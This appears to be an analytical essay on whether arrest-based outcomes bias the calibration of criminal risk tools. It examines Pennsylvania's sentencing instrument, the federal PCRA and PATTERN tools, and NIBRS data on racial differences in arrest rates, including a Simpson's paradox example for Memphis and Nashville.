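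The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing moved from re-arrest to reconviction, and apparently recalculated its figures as well as rewording the rule. In April 2018 it put recidivism for crimes against a person at 11%. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives a figure slightly under 5%.

The Commission lists the use of convictions to define recidivism among its steps to reduce racial impact. But a conviction requires an arrest, so the definition still misses people who reoffend without being arrested. It also excludes charges in other states and in federal court, so someone who leaves prison in Philadelphia and is convicted of a robbery in New Jersey counts as not having reoffended.

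### The objections and the Commission's answer

At hearings in December 2018, many witnesses said the tool would reinforce racial disparities, according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018). The state was then imprisoning Black people at nine times the rate of white people. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's delegates voted unanimously to ask the Commission to reject its own proposal. Critics of the final version objected that it relied on criminal history data, which they considered discriminatory.

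The Commission answered that the tool was about equally accurate across races. It said that where accuracy differed, "Black offenders are favored", because the tool underestimated their risk. The Commission called this bias moderate and said the field seemed to accept it.

But the objection, if correct, undermines the answer, because a score that looks too low for Black people may be about right if police arrest them more readily than white people for the same conduct. The Commission reports both the public's concern about unequal treatment throughout the justice system and the underestimate of Black people's risk, but does not consider that unequal treatment might explain the underestimate.

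Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool at the Commission's request. They found that 48% of the people rated high risk did not recidivate, while 16% of those rated low risk did, and they advised the Commission to use only the low-risk rating. The Commission replied that the tool had rated 77% of the recidivists as high risk and 64% of the others as low risk. The critics relied on predictive value and the tool's maker on error rates, the reverse of the COMPAS dispute.

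The Commission's figures make the tool look better than it is. They come from a table that divides 45,852 people almost equally between low and high risk. The table has no row for typical risk, although about two-thirds of offenders were in that category at the time. It also does not separate people by race.

*Coin Toss* (Vogt, 2020) reported that the tool would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The Commission's executive director considered 66% good for the field. If that figure is the share of correct predictions, predicting that nobody would recidivate would have done just as well, because 67% of the people in the data did not.

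The Commission kept the high-risk category but raised its threshold from 10 points to 12, which reduced the share of people in it from about 16% to under 5%. It also hid the scores from judges, as the bar association had suggested. If the tool rates a person as low or high risk, the sentencing form now says only "Additional Information Recommended", and the judge can order a fuller report. The Commission approved this version by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019 (WITF, *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019), and courts had to start using it on 1 July 2020.

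The Commission disavows any use of the tool to increase punishment, but The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* warns that the information might influence sentences anyway. In practice, the tool may have had little influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which studied how the state's criminal court judges had responded to the tool since 2020, found that they overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations.

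The tool remains in force, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still listed it on its *Risk Assessment* page in September 2026. The commission's rules require a revalidation every three years, and it has published one. A revalidation that uses the official definition of recidivism can show whether the scores still predict reconviction, but not whether police miss more reoffenders in one racial group than in another.

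### How few missed arrests would explain the gap

Fogliato and colleagues had the Commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, but not its tool. They built their own score by logistic regression and tested it on 55,031 people whom they had held out, 65.4% of them white. Their outcome was re-arrest, so this was not a test of the version that Pennsylvania adopted. But their score had the same problem that the Commission had reported. Among people with similar scores, white people were re-arrested less often than Black people, so the score overstated white risk. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but this is a slip, since it contradicts the regression result and the rest of the analysis.)

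When Black people are re-arrested more often than white people with the same age and record, a score that leaves out race will underestimate the risk of re-arrest for Black people and overestimate it for white people, because it reflects an average of the two groups. The data cannot show whether the groups differ in how often they reoffend or in how often the police catch them.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the hidden-reoffender method they had used on COMPAS, again treating Black people's outcomes as fully known. The score could pass the regression test for calibration if 3% of the white people were hidden reoffenders, and it could still pass at up to 13%, depending on which people were hidden. Above 13%, the score could be understating white people's risk, the reverse of what the arrest records suggest.

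They also compared re-arrest rates at each of ten score levels. The score failed this test badly, and the gap was widest at the highest levels. Yet 1,001 white reoffenders who were not re-arrested would be enough for it to pass. The test covers 31,607 white people (about 4,400 fewer than 65.4% of the held-out group), and 13,552 of them were re-arrested. Adding the 1,001 gives 14,553 white reoffenders, so police would have missed 6.9% of them.

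The 1,001 is 3.2% of all white people in the test, which agrees well with the regression. At the upper figure of 13%, police would have missed about 23% of white reoffenders. The score could therefore be calibrated if the difference in policing were anywhere from small to substantial.

The figure of 1,001 hidden reoffenders is a best case, because the researchers placed them at the score levels that would bring the two groups closest together. They put 879 in the top five levels and none in the fourth or fifth. If the real hidden reoffenders were spread differently, it could take more of them to close the gap.

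Still, the pattern is roughly what a constant difference in arrest probability would produce. Missing 7% of reoffenders lowers a re-arrest rate of 15% by one percentage point, but it lowers a rate of 70% by five. The gap could therefore widen at high scores if police catch white reoffenders slightly less often. The pattern would also fit if white people with long records reoffend less than Black people with similar records.

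### Whether to correct the scores

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to adjust each group's scores to match its recorded outcomes. Here that means lowering white people's scores relative to Black people's. More Black people would then be marked high risk and more white people low risk, which would widen the racial gap that the tool's critics already feared.

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people all have a score of 48%, and police re-arrest 465 of the white people and 500 of the Black people. The data alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations in the last two rows of this table.

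| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 46.5% | 50% |
| Score before correction | 48% | 48% |
| Score after correction | 46.5% | 50% |
| True reoffence rate if police catch everyone | 46.5% | 50% |
| True reoffence rate if police miss 7% of white reoffenders | 50% | 50% |

If police catch everyone who reoffends, the correction is right. But if they miss 7% of the white reoffenders, the original scores treated equally risky people equally, and the correction brings an error from the arrest data into the scores. With a cut-off of 48%, the tool would have flagged all 2,000 people before the correction. Afterwards it would flag all the Black people and none of the white people. A small correction like this only makes a difference for people close to a cut-off.

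In Pennsylvania, the same note appears on the form for low-risk and high-risk people, which reduces the effect. But the legislature originally wanted the tool to find low-risk people who could stay out of prison, and a correction would put more white people in that category.

The Commission already corrects for sex in this way. Men get one point and women none, because 35% of men and 26% of women recidivated. Under the earlier threshold of 10 points, removing that point would have lowered the share of women rated low risk from 30.5% to 17.3% and raised the share rated high risk from 7.9% to 14%. The Commission kept the point to avoid overstating women's risk. Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania had objected that the point was unconstitutional gender discrimination.

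Similar reasoning could justify adding a point for being Black, if one trusted the arrest records, but the Commission excluded race. Its adjustment for sex relies on the same records. If police are more likely to arrest men than women for the same conduct, that adjustment also partly reflects police behaviour rather than reoffending.

The low figure of 6.9% means that the finding of miscalibration is fragile, but not that it is false or can be ignored. Fogliato and colleagues rightly conclude that a small gap in the likelihood of arrest "could fully account" for the miscalibration, but nothing in the Pennsylvania data shows that such a gap exists. If police instead miss more Black reoffenders than white ones, the score overstates white risk by even more than the records suggest, and leaving the score uncorrected is unfair to white people near the cut-off.

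Leaving the scores uncorrected seems better while the direction of the policing gap is unknown. The apparent error is small, and correcting it would certainly widen the disparity in who is marked high risk but might not make the scores more accurate. This is a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and evidence about arrests could change it. For drug offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. That supports leaving the scores alone. Police records of assault and robbery support correcting them, and Pennsylvania's outcome combines all of these offences in a single yes or no.

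## Federal risk tools and the case for counting only violent arrests

If police treat drug offences and assaults differently, an auditor can count only arrests for violent crime, where officers may have less choice about whom to arrest. Researchers tested the American federal probation tool against both any arrest and violent arrest, and the federal prison tool produces separate scores for the two.

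### The probation tool

Probation officers complete the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins federal supervision. The score helps them decide how closely to supervise the person and which services to offer. The tool has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Half the points come from a criminal history scale, which also includes age, and the rest cover work and education, social ties, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change.

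*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested the PCRA for racial bias. Lowenkamp, who also co-wrote one of the replies to ProPublica, worked at the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool. Skeem and Lowenkamp started with 48,475 eligible people and paired each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence. This left 33,074 people (the abstract gives 34,794), typically men of about 39 with a drug conviction. Over an average of nearly three years, police arrested 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group for any offence. For violent offences, they arrested 9% of the Black group and 6% of the white group.

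Skeem and Lowenkamp used the same kind of calibration regression that others applied to COMPAS, with an extra term for the interaction between race and score:

log-odds of arrest = *b*₀ + *b*₁(score) + *b*₂(race) + *b*₃(race × score).

If *b*₂ is nonzero, Black and white people with the same score have different arrest rates. If *b*₃ is nonzero, an extra point on the score raises the risk of arrest more in one group than in the other.

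For any arrest, the PCRA passed at a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which Skeem and Lowenkamp chose because even trivial differences become statistically significant in such a large sample. It would have failed on both terms at the usual 5% threshold, but the differences were small. For violent arrest, an extra point meant the same in both groups, but white people were less likely to be arrested than Black people with the same score. Among people rated moderate risk, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people were arrested for a violent offense. In the larger unmatched sample, the PCRA overstated white people's risk of both outcomes.

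After matching, Black people scored 7.4 points on average and white people 6.2, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history accounted for 66% of this gap, and work and education for another 28%. Without matching, the averages were 7.7 and 5.8, and criminal history accounted for 73% of the gap. Among the criminal history items, the number of prior arrests differed most between the groups.

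Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the view that criminal history is a proxy for race, since it predicts violent arrest much better than race does. They describe it as a mediator, meaning that race is linked to criminal history, which is linked to later arrest. They estimate that 76% of the association between race and later violent arrest runs through criminal history. This estimate doesn't show what the criminal records measure. The analysis could give the same figure if police had arrested Black people more often for the same conduct, because that difference would also run through criminal history.

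### The argument for violent arrests

Skeem and Lowenkamp base their main conclusions on violent arrest, which they call "the most unbiased criterion available". They argue that police have less discretion over violent crime than over drug use or public-order offences, and that the racial make-up of arrestees roughly matches what victims report. For example, about 60% of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black, and about the same share of people arrested for robbery are Black. They add that surveys in which people report their own offences show similar racial differences, particularly for serious and violent crime.

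The comparison with victims' reports is useful because equal shares imply equal arrest probabilities. Let *s* be the Black share of robbers, *a* the Black share of people arrested for robbery, and *p*(B) and *p*(W) the arrest probabilities for Black and white robbers. Leaving other groups aside,

*p*(B)/*p*(W) = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*s*/(1 − *s*)].

If both shares are 60%, the ratio is 1. If the Black share of arrests, *a*, were 65%, Black robbers would be 24% more likely to be arrested than white ones, and if it were 55%, they would be 19% less likely. The Pennsylvania result could be explained by police missing 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black ones, but that would raise the Black share of arrests from 60% to only 61.7%, a change too small to detect by comparing two figures of "about 60%".

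So the comparison is good evidence against a large national bias in robbery arrests, but it can't rule out a bias large enough to change an audit. It also covers only robbery, while Skeem and Lowenkamp's definition of violence also includes homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault and assault. In assault cases, an officer who breaks up a fight can often choose whether to arrest anyone. Police records of individual incidents allow a more direct test, and they suggest that police miss more Black than white offenders.

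Skeem and Lowenkamp also consider whether biased criminal records might simply predict biased arrests. They reject this explanation for three reasons. Criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races. The PCRA's other items, such as unemployment and drug problems, improve the prediction. Similar tools predict both arrests and self-reported offending.

The last two reasons are good evidence that such tools measure something about conduct. But a tool can measure conduct within each group even if arrest records exaggerate or hide the difference between groups. The first reason is even weaker, because past arrests could predict future ones equally well in both groups if police watched one group more closely both before and after the assessment.

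In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also suggest training models on arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to label bias. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp in support, but see no easy solution to the problem.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also propose letting the model take group membership into account. If police record arrests differently across racial groups, a prior arrest may predict a different level of risk in each. For example, if the probability of arrest is 20% in one group and 10% in the other, a prior arrest stands for an average of five offences in the first and ten in the second. A model that leaves out group membership has to give both arrests the same weight, whereas separate models can learn the difference. They compare this to tools with separate versions for women, who are typically less likely than men with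 similar records to commit a future violent crime. A judge would then apply the same risk threshold to everyone.

The second proposal depends on the first because separate models correct for misleading inputs only if the outcome is accurate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. If the outcome is biased too, separate models will learn that bias, and correcting Pennsylvania's scores by race carries the same risk. The law is also an obstacle, since American courts presume that government decisions based explicitly on race are suspect and examine them closely.

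### PATTERN and what its scores decide

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess the recidivism risk of everyone in federal prison. The resulting tool, PATTERN, has separate scores for general and violent recidivism, each with a version for men and a version for women. Race is not an input. Each score places a person at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

These ratings affect how soon people can leave prison. For every 30 days of successful participation in programmes, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer. They earn five more if they are rated minimum or low risk on both the general and violent scores and their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the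 prison system will apply their credits.

General recidivism means any re-arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release. The only traffic arrests it includes are those for drunk driving. The American Civil Liberties Union points out that people can be returned to prison for a technical violation of release conditions, without committing a new crime.

In PATTERN, violent recidivism means a re-arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent offence. Including weapons arrests weakens the case for using this outcome. Police often find illegal guns by stopping and searching people, so these arrests depend on police discretion much as drug arrests do. Skeem and Lowenkamp's definition does not list weapons offences, so their argument does not fully apply to PATTERN.

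The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released between October 2018 and September 2019. They left prison before the tool, PATTERN, came into use, so the reviewers calculated their scores from prison records. The general and violent scores usually agreed, but 2,445 men and 625 women were at higher risk only on the general score, and 1,597 men and 47 women only on the violent score. Using the violent score alone, with the same cut-offs, would have moved 3,070 people into the lower-risk group.

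### Opposite errors under the two outcomes

The reviewers used much the same regression test as Skeem and Lowenkamp. The table compares each group's recidivism rate with that of white people of the same sex and score, in percentage points. "Lower" means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people, and "higher" means PATTERN underpredicts it. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance (*p* above 0.05).

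| Group | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 6.6 lower | 4.9 higher |
| Hispanic men | 4.3 lower | 1.3 higher |
| Native American men | 12.5 higher | 1.4 higher* |
| Asian men | 9.3 lower | 2.1 lower* |
| Black women | 7.9 lower | 1.6 higher |
| Hispanic women | 4.4 lower | 0.9 higher* |
| Native American women | 11.1 higher | 2.2 higher* |
| Asian women | 9.9 lower* | 3.3 lower* |

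An auditor who counts any re-arrest or return to prison will conclude that PATTERN overstates Black men's and women's risk of reoffending, while one who counts only violent arrests will conclude that PATTERN understates it. The PCRA results shifted in the same direction, with almost no racial difference for any arrest but a slight overstatement of white people's risk for violent arrest.

In the general result, Black people were re-arrested less often than white people with the same scores. Biased policing would seem to produce the opposite, because if police arrest Black people more readily for drug and other minor offences, their re-arrest rate should be too high for their scores. One possible explanation is that heavier policing, by adding to criminal records, raised their scores even more than it raised the share re-arrested at least once. The review does not establish the cause.

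If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, the reviews may understate how much the general score overpredicts reoffending by Black people. Suppose that 50% of white men and 43% of Black men with the same score are re-arrested. If police catch 80% of white reoffenders and 90% of Black ones, the true reoffence rates are about 63% and 48%, a gap of 15 points rather than 7.

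Heavier policing of Black people could explain the violent result, but only if police missed many more white reoffenders than Black ones. If 16% of white men and 21% of Black men with the same score are re-arrested for a violent offense, the true rates would be equal if police missed 24% of the white reoffenders and none of the Black ones. That is far more than the 6.9% needed in Pennsylvania, so this finding is less fragile. If police instead miss more Black than white offenders for assault and robbery, the violent score understates Black men's risk by more than the review suggests, though the weapons arrests make it hard to be sure.

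These two conclusions are compatible because they concern different crimes. The separate models by race that Corbett-Davies and Goel propose would therefore lower Black people's general risk scores but raise their violent risk scores. Since prisoners need a low rating on both to earn extra credits, it is unclear how many Black prisoners would benefit.

Other fairness measures depend less on the choice of outcome. The figures below come from the review's counts for men, where a medium or high rating counts as a flag.

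| Measure | General, white men | General, Black men | Violent, white men | Violent, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 13% | 25% |
| Share flagged | 38% | 59% | 35% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 29% | 47% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 28% | 19% |
| Flagged men with the outcome | 72% | 66% | 27% | 36% |

Predictive value is higher for white men on the general score and for Black men on the violent one. But the false positive rate is much higher for Black men on both, as it was with COMPAS and its violence score. The gap between Black and white men in the share flagged is 21 points on both scores. Switching to violent arrest would therefore do almost nothing to reduce disparate impact among men, even though it reverses the finding on predictive bias.

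### What has changed since the first reviews

The overprediction of Black people's general risk has grown. For Black women, it rose from 6.9 points among those released in fiscal 2018 to 7.9 among those released in fiscal 2019, and the reviewers say it also worsened for Black men. For Hispanic men, it fell from about 6 points to just over 4. The Justice Department changed the cut-offs for the general score in April 2022, which reduced the racial gap in ratings. But new cut-offs cannot fix the overprediction, because they don't change the scores.

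In January 2026, GAO still described the August 2024 review as the most recent, and the Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no later one. The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. Some of them had received PATTERN scores before release and may have earned extra credits, but the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may also have changed whom police arrested. The credits remain in use, and in September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a dedicated office to oversee them.

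The Justice Department has been exploring reconviction as an alternative to re-arrest. Civil-rights groups had asked for this, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022). The American Civil Liberties Union argued there that arrests measure policing more reliably than crime, and cited Fogliato and colleagues to question the use of violent arrests as well. It called a switch to convictions a "critical but partial solution".

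The Department had earlier refused, citing a lack of data and the value of using the same definition as other federal agencies. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to assemble reconviction data, but GAO reported in 2026 that it was too soon to tell if this would succeed. As in Pennsylvania, reconviction data would still leave out everyone the police never caught.

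### The costs of a narrower outcome

Violent arrests are much less common than arrests in general, so estimates based on them are less precise. Among the women in the PATTERN review, 31% had a general recidivism event but only 5.5% (285 women) had a violent one. Those 285 included 92 white women, 87 Black women and one Asian woman. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC is 0.76 to 0.79 for the women's general score and 0.72 to 0.77 for their violent score. With so few violent events, an audit could easily miss a real difference between racial groups.

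Flags for rare events are also wrong more often. Of the 389 women the violent score rated medium or high risk, 82% had no violent re-arrest within three years. Of those flagged by the women's general score, 39% had no recorded recidivism. Some women in both groups will have reoffended without it being recorded, but a prison that relied on the violent score would still withhold credits mostly from women with no recorded violence after release.

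Counting only violent arrests also leaves out most recorded recidivism. In the PCRA study, about three-quarters of the people who were re-arrested had no new arrest for violence. In the PATTERN review, the same was true of about 60% of the men and 82% of the women who were re-arrested or returned to prison. A tool trained on violent arrests would count someone who went back to burglary or drug dealing as a success, unless police also arrested that person for violence.

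How much it matters to leave out nonviolent arrests depends on the decision. For early release, the public and the courts may care most about violence, so ignoring drug possession could be an advantage. A probation officer deciding who needs drug treatment would find a broader outcome more useful. Either way, counting only violent arrests may reduce the difference in arrest probability between groups, but it will still miss many reoffenders.

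Counting only violent arrests as the outcome does not change a tool's inputs, which still reflect any uneven policing of minor offences. The PCRA gives up to three points for prior arrests of any kind, with all three given for seven or more arrests. PATTERN uses the criminal history points from federal sentencing, which reflect earlier sentences, including those for drug offences. Criminal history can add as many as 15 points to the men's violent score, more than the 14 available for a recent history of serious violence.

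## Violent crime in the police records of 16 states

The case for auditing tools on violent arrests depends on police arresting violent offenders of different races at about the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), the FBI's collection of police records on individual crimes. Police file a record for each crime they know about, even if they make no arrest. Researchers can calculate the share of recorded crimes that led to an arrest, and compare it between Black and white offenders when the record gives the offender's race.

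### Arrest rates by race and offence

The study covers 2007 to 2016 and the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014, including Tennessee, Michigan, Virginia and South Carolina. Fogliato and colleagues kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each either Black or white, and dropped those that police had closed by exceptional means. That left about 3.5 million incidents, three-quarters of them simple assaults, the least serious kind. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of incidents with a Black offender.

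| Offence | Incidents | Black share of offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 76% | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 46% | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 39% | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 9,181 | 52% | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 31% | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

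For robbery and assault, the gap is large and runs the opposite way from the one for drug offences. Arrest data would leave out 81% of the recorded robberies by Black offenders and 64% of those by white offenders. (The white group includes most Hispanic people, because many agencies left the field for ethnicity blank.)

The victim's race matters too, as the next table shows.

| Offence | White offender, white victim | Black offender, white victim | White offender, Black victim | Black offender, Black victim |
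|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 37% | 21% | 30% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 51% | 51% | 43% |
| Simple assault | 58% | 49% | 47% | 42% |
| Murder | 73% | 71% | 71% | 66% |
| Rape | 27% | 22% | 23% | 27% |

In assaults where the offender and victim were of different races, police made an arrest about equally often whether the offender was Black or white. Most assaults involve people of the same race, so the overall gap in arrest rates comes mainly from the difference between white offenders' assaults on white victims and Black offenders' assaults on Black victims. Those assaults tend to happen in different places, which may have different police forces.

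### Memphis and Nashville

Arrest rates for simple assault vary widely by state. Police made an arrest in under 35% of cases in Arkansas, 79% in Delaware and 82% in Vermont. Black and white offenders are also spread unevenly across states, which explains why the average racial gap in arrest rates within a state is less than half the overall gap.

The same thing happens within states. Of the three states that Fogliato and colleagues examined closely, Tennessee had the largest gap between the arrest rates for Black and white offenders, at 20 points. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville and its surrounding area, where 57% were Black. The rates for Black and white offenders were similar within each city, but combining the two cities produces a gap of 15 points.

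To see how, suppose each city has 1,000 assaults and its police ignore race entirely.

| | Assaults by Black offenders | Arrests of Black offenders | Assaults by white offenders | Arrests of white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis (26%) | 890 | 231 | 110 | 29 |
| Nashville (54%) | 570 | 308 | 430 | 232 |
| Both cities | 1,460 | 539 (37%) | 540 | 261 (48%) |

The combined gap is 11 points, although neither city has a gap. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Black offenders have a lower combined arrest rate because more of them are in Memphis, where police make fewer arrests. Changing the relative number of assaults in the two cities can raise the gap to about 12 points at most, so roughly 3 of the 15 points must come from differences within the cities. That fits the data for Tennessee's 14 core cities, where the gap averaged 4 points.

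Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures. It has 36% of the state's Black offenders and 2% of its white ones, and its arrest rate is 20%, compared with 43% elsewhere. South Carolina is different because the racial gap is large both in its core cities and around them, but there too, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tend to make arrests less often. When Fogliato and colleagues compared offenders within the same agency, they still generally found somewhat higher arrest rates for white offenders.

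Suppose a tool is trained on re-arrests from both cities. The training data contains 1,000 released people from each city, with the same racial mix as in the table, and 40% of every group commits one simple assault that the police hear about. Police re-arrest 10.4% of the people in Memphis and 21.6% of those in Nashville. Across both cities, they re-arrest 14.8% of Black people and 19.3% of white people.

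If the tool has no information that distinguishes these people, it will give them all a score of 16%. The scores are fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance of reoffending. But an auditor who compares them with re-arrests will conclude that the tool overstates Black people's risk and understates white people's. As in the Pennsylvania example, adjusting the scores to match re-arrests would add the difference in policing to the scores, but here the tool would rate Black people as lower risk than white people who are equally likely to reoffend.

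If the model includes the city, the tool will score people in Memphis at about 10% and people in Nashville at about 22%, and pass a calibration test in both cities, even though all of them are equally likely to reoffend. Leaving the city out may not prevent this gap, because counts of prior arrests also reflect the difference in policing. A separate tool for each city would at least avoid comparing people across cities, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most jurisdictions lack the data to build one.

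Differences in arrest rates between offences cause similar errors. Police make an arrest in about a quarter of recorded rapes but more than half of aggravated assaults. If two people are equally likely to reoffend, one by committing rape and the other by committing aggravated assault, a tool trained to predict re-arrest for any violent crime will rate the person likely to commit rape as much less risky. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that developers account for these differences or build tools that each predict one type of crime.

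### Whether race matters for otherwise similar crimes

Location explains much of the gap in arrest rates, but white and Black offenders may also differ in the crimes they commit. A robber whom the victim knows is easier to find than a stranger. Fogliato and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression for each offence to predict arrest from the offender's race and other facts, such as the ages and sexes of offender and victim, whether they knew each other, injuries, weapons, the state, and the share of the police agency's offenders who are Black.

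With these factors held constant, the odds of arrest for robbery were 27% higher for white offenders than for Black ones, but for assault they were only 3% to 4% higher. The differences for murder and rape did not reach the study's threshold for significance. The odds differed much more by agency. For assault, they were less than half as high in an agency where 90% of offenders are Black as in one where 10% are.

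Fogliato and colleagues checked the assumption behind these estimates that race has the same effect in every kind of incident. To make their diagnostic, a focal slope plot, they grouped the incidents by one factor at a time and refitted the model within each group. If the model were correct, the coefficient for the offender's race would be about the same in every group.

The effect of race on the chance of arrest varied in size and sometimes reversed. When the victim was white, white offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. When the victim was Black, the difference was smaller, and for rape and simple assault it reversed. For assault, the difference also varied by police agency. White offenders were more likely to be arrested in agencies with a mix of Black and white offenders, but the difference was weak or reversed where nearly all offenders belonged to one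 group. A single estimate of the effect of race therefore averages over situations in which the effect differs, and it depends on which crimes are in the sample.

Earlier work with NIBRS relied on single estimates of this kind. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003), in *Race and the probability of arrest*, also found that police were more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and for both kinds of assault, but found no significant difference for rape after adjusting for the circumstances. Pope and Snyder, in *Race as a Factor in Juvenile Arrests*, used the same approach to study juveniles. According to Kresnak and Boyle (2003), in *Is Race a Factor in Arrests?*, the federal office that sponsored that study said the research had found no direct evidence that race affects decisions to take juveniles into custody for violent crime. The result stirred debate because several other studies had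 attributed the over-representation of minorities to the justice system.

Such studies leave out anything that police know but NIBRS does not record, such as the suspect's criminal history. Stolzenberg (2020) found a substantial link between race and arrest, but it may have been spurious because it no longer held after adjusting for prior record. The exception was Black suspects with a record and a white victim, who were almost three times more likely to be arrested. This matters for risk tools because most people they score have a record, whereas the average arrest rates in NIBRS also include people with no previous police contact.

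### Mixed-race pairs of offenders

Lantz and Wenger (2020), in *The co-offender as counterfactual*, compared people who committed a crime together. This held the place, victim and offence constant without measuring them. If one partner is Black and the other white, differences between cities such as Memphis and Nashville cannot explain why police arrest only one of them.

One study used NIBRS data on more than 400,000 pairs of co-offenders from 2003 to 2012. Across all violent incidents, arrest was less likely when the offender was Black, as in the other studies. But within mixed-race pairs, the odds of arrest were 3.1% higher for the Black partner, according to a Florida State University press release, *Researchers find black offenders more likely to be arrested than white offenders* (2019). The difference is small. If the white partner's chance of arrest is 40%, the Black partner's is 40.7%.

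In the release, Wenger argues that the design rules out every legal reason for treating the partners differently and leaves only bias and discrimination. That goes too far, because the partners may have played different parts in the crime, and NIBRS does not record which of them used a weapon. One may also have a criminal record or have been easier to find. Still, the design accounts for differences between places much better than a regression can, and its result is a good reason not to interpret the higher arrest rates for white offenders as leniency towards Black offenders.

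The two findings are compatible. Police may be slightly more likely to arrest the Black partner in a shared crime, while Black offenders in general face a lower chance of arrest because more of them live where police make few arrests. The pairs are the right evidence on whether officers discriminate. But the cause of a gap in the chance of arrest doesn't matter for label bias, because a reoffender is missing from the data whether police made too little effort or deliberately let him go. An auditor therefore needs the total gap across the area the tool's data come from, which is one county for COMPAS in Broward, the state for Pennsylvania's tool, and the whole country for the federal tools.

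### Comparing arrests with what victims say

Fogliato and colleagues cite Beck and Blumstein (2018), who concluded from national data that arrests for violent crime could be an almost racially unbiased stand-in for involvement in it. Like Skeem and Lowenkamp, Beck and Blumstein compared arrestees with the offenders whom victims describe, in this case in the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS).

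Beck (2021) made this comparison for a single year in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*. Black people were 29% of the violent offenders whom victims described, 35% of the offenders in incidents that the police heard about, and 33% of the people arrested. For serious violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault), the figures were 36%, 43% and 36%.

The calculation used earlier for robbery converts these shares into Black offenders' chance of arrest relative to white offenders'. Beck counts Hispanic people separately, while NIBRS mostly counts them as white, so the table shows the results both ways.

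| Crimes | Hispanic people counted | All crimes in the survey | Crimes reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violence | Separately | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| All nonfatal violence | As white | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Serious violence | Separately | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Serious violence | As white | 0.99 | 0.74 |

In the last row, where the definitions are closest to those in NIBRS, Black offenders in reported crimes are about a quarter less likely to be arrested. The NIBRS study has the same ratio overall (42% against 56%), so the two sources' results differ less than their headline conclusions. The ratios are higher for all crimes than for reported ones because victims in the 2018 survey were more likely to tell the police about Black offenders, which offsets the lower chance of arrest after a report.

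All of these ratios have wide margins of error. Beck found no statistically significant difference between the Black share of offenders and the Black share of arrestees in any of the comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that chances of arrest can be roughly equal on average but differ between cities or offences. A tool used in Memphis would reflect the arrest rates there, not the average.

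### Why police make fewer arrests in Black areas

Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. One is that police put less effort into crimes against Black people, which criminologists call benign neglect. Most violence involves people of the same race, so this neglect would also lead to fewer arrests of Black offenders. Police with limited resources may still investigate murder and rape thoroughly, because these crimes attract attention and leave officers less discretion. That would explain why the racial gap is large for robbery and assault but small for murder and rape.

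Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had more officers per resident but also more crime, and the number of officers per incident was unrelated to that share. A simple shortage of officers therefore seems an unlikely cause. These figures can't confirm or rule out neglect, because they don't measure how much time officers spend on a case or whether they believe the victim.

The other explanation is that victims and witnesses cooperate less. Police usually need their help to identify a suspect, but people may refuse because they distrust the police, fear retaliation or live among neighbours who disapprove of informing. Many studies have found that Black Americans view the police more negatively, and they have reasons to, since over-policing and misconduct are more common in mostly Black areas. Neglect and distrust can also reinforce each other, since people have little reason to help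 a police force that rarely solves crimes against them.

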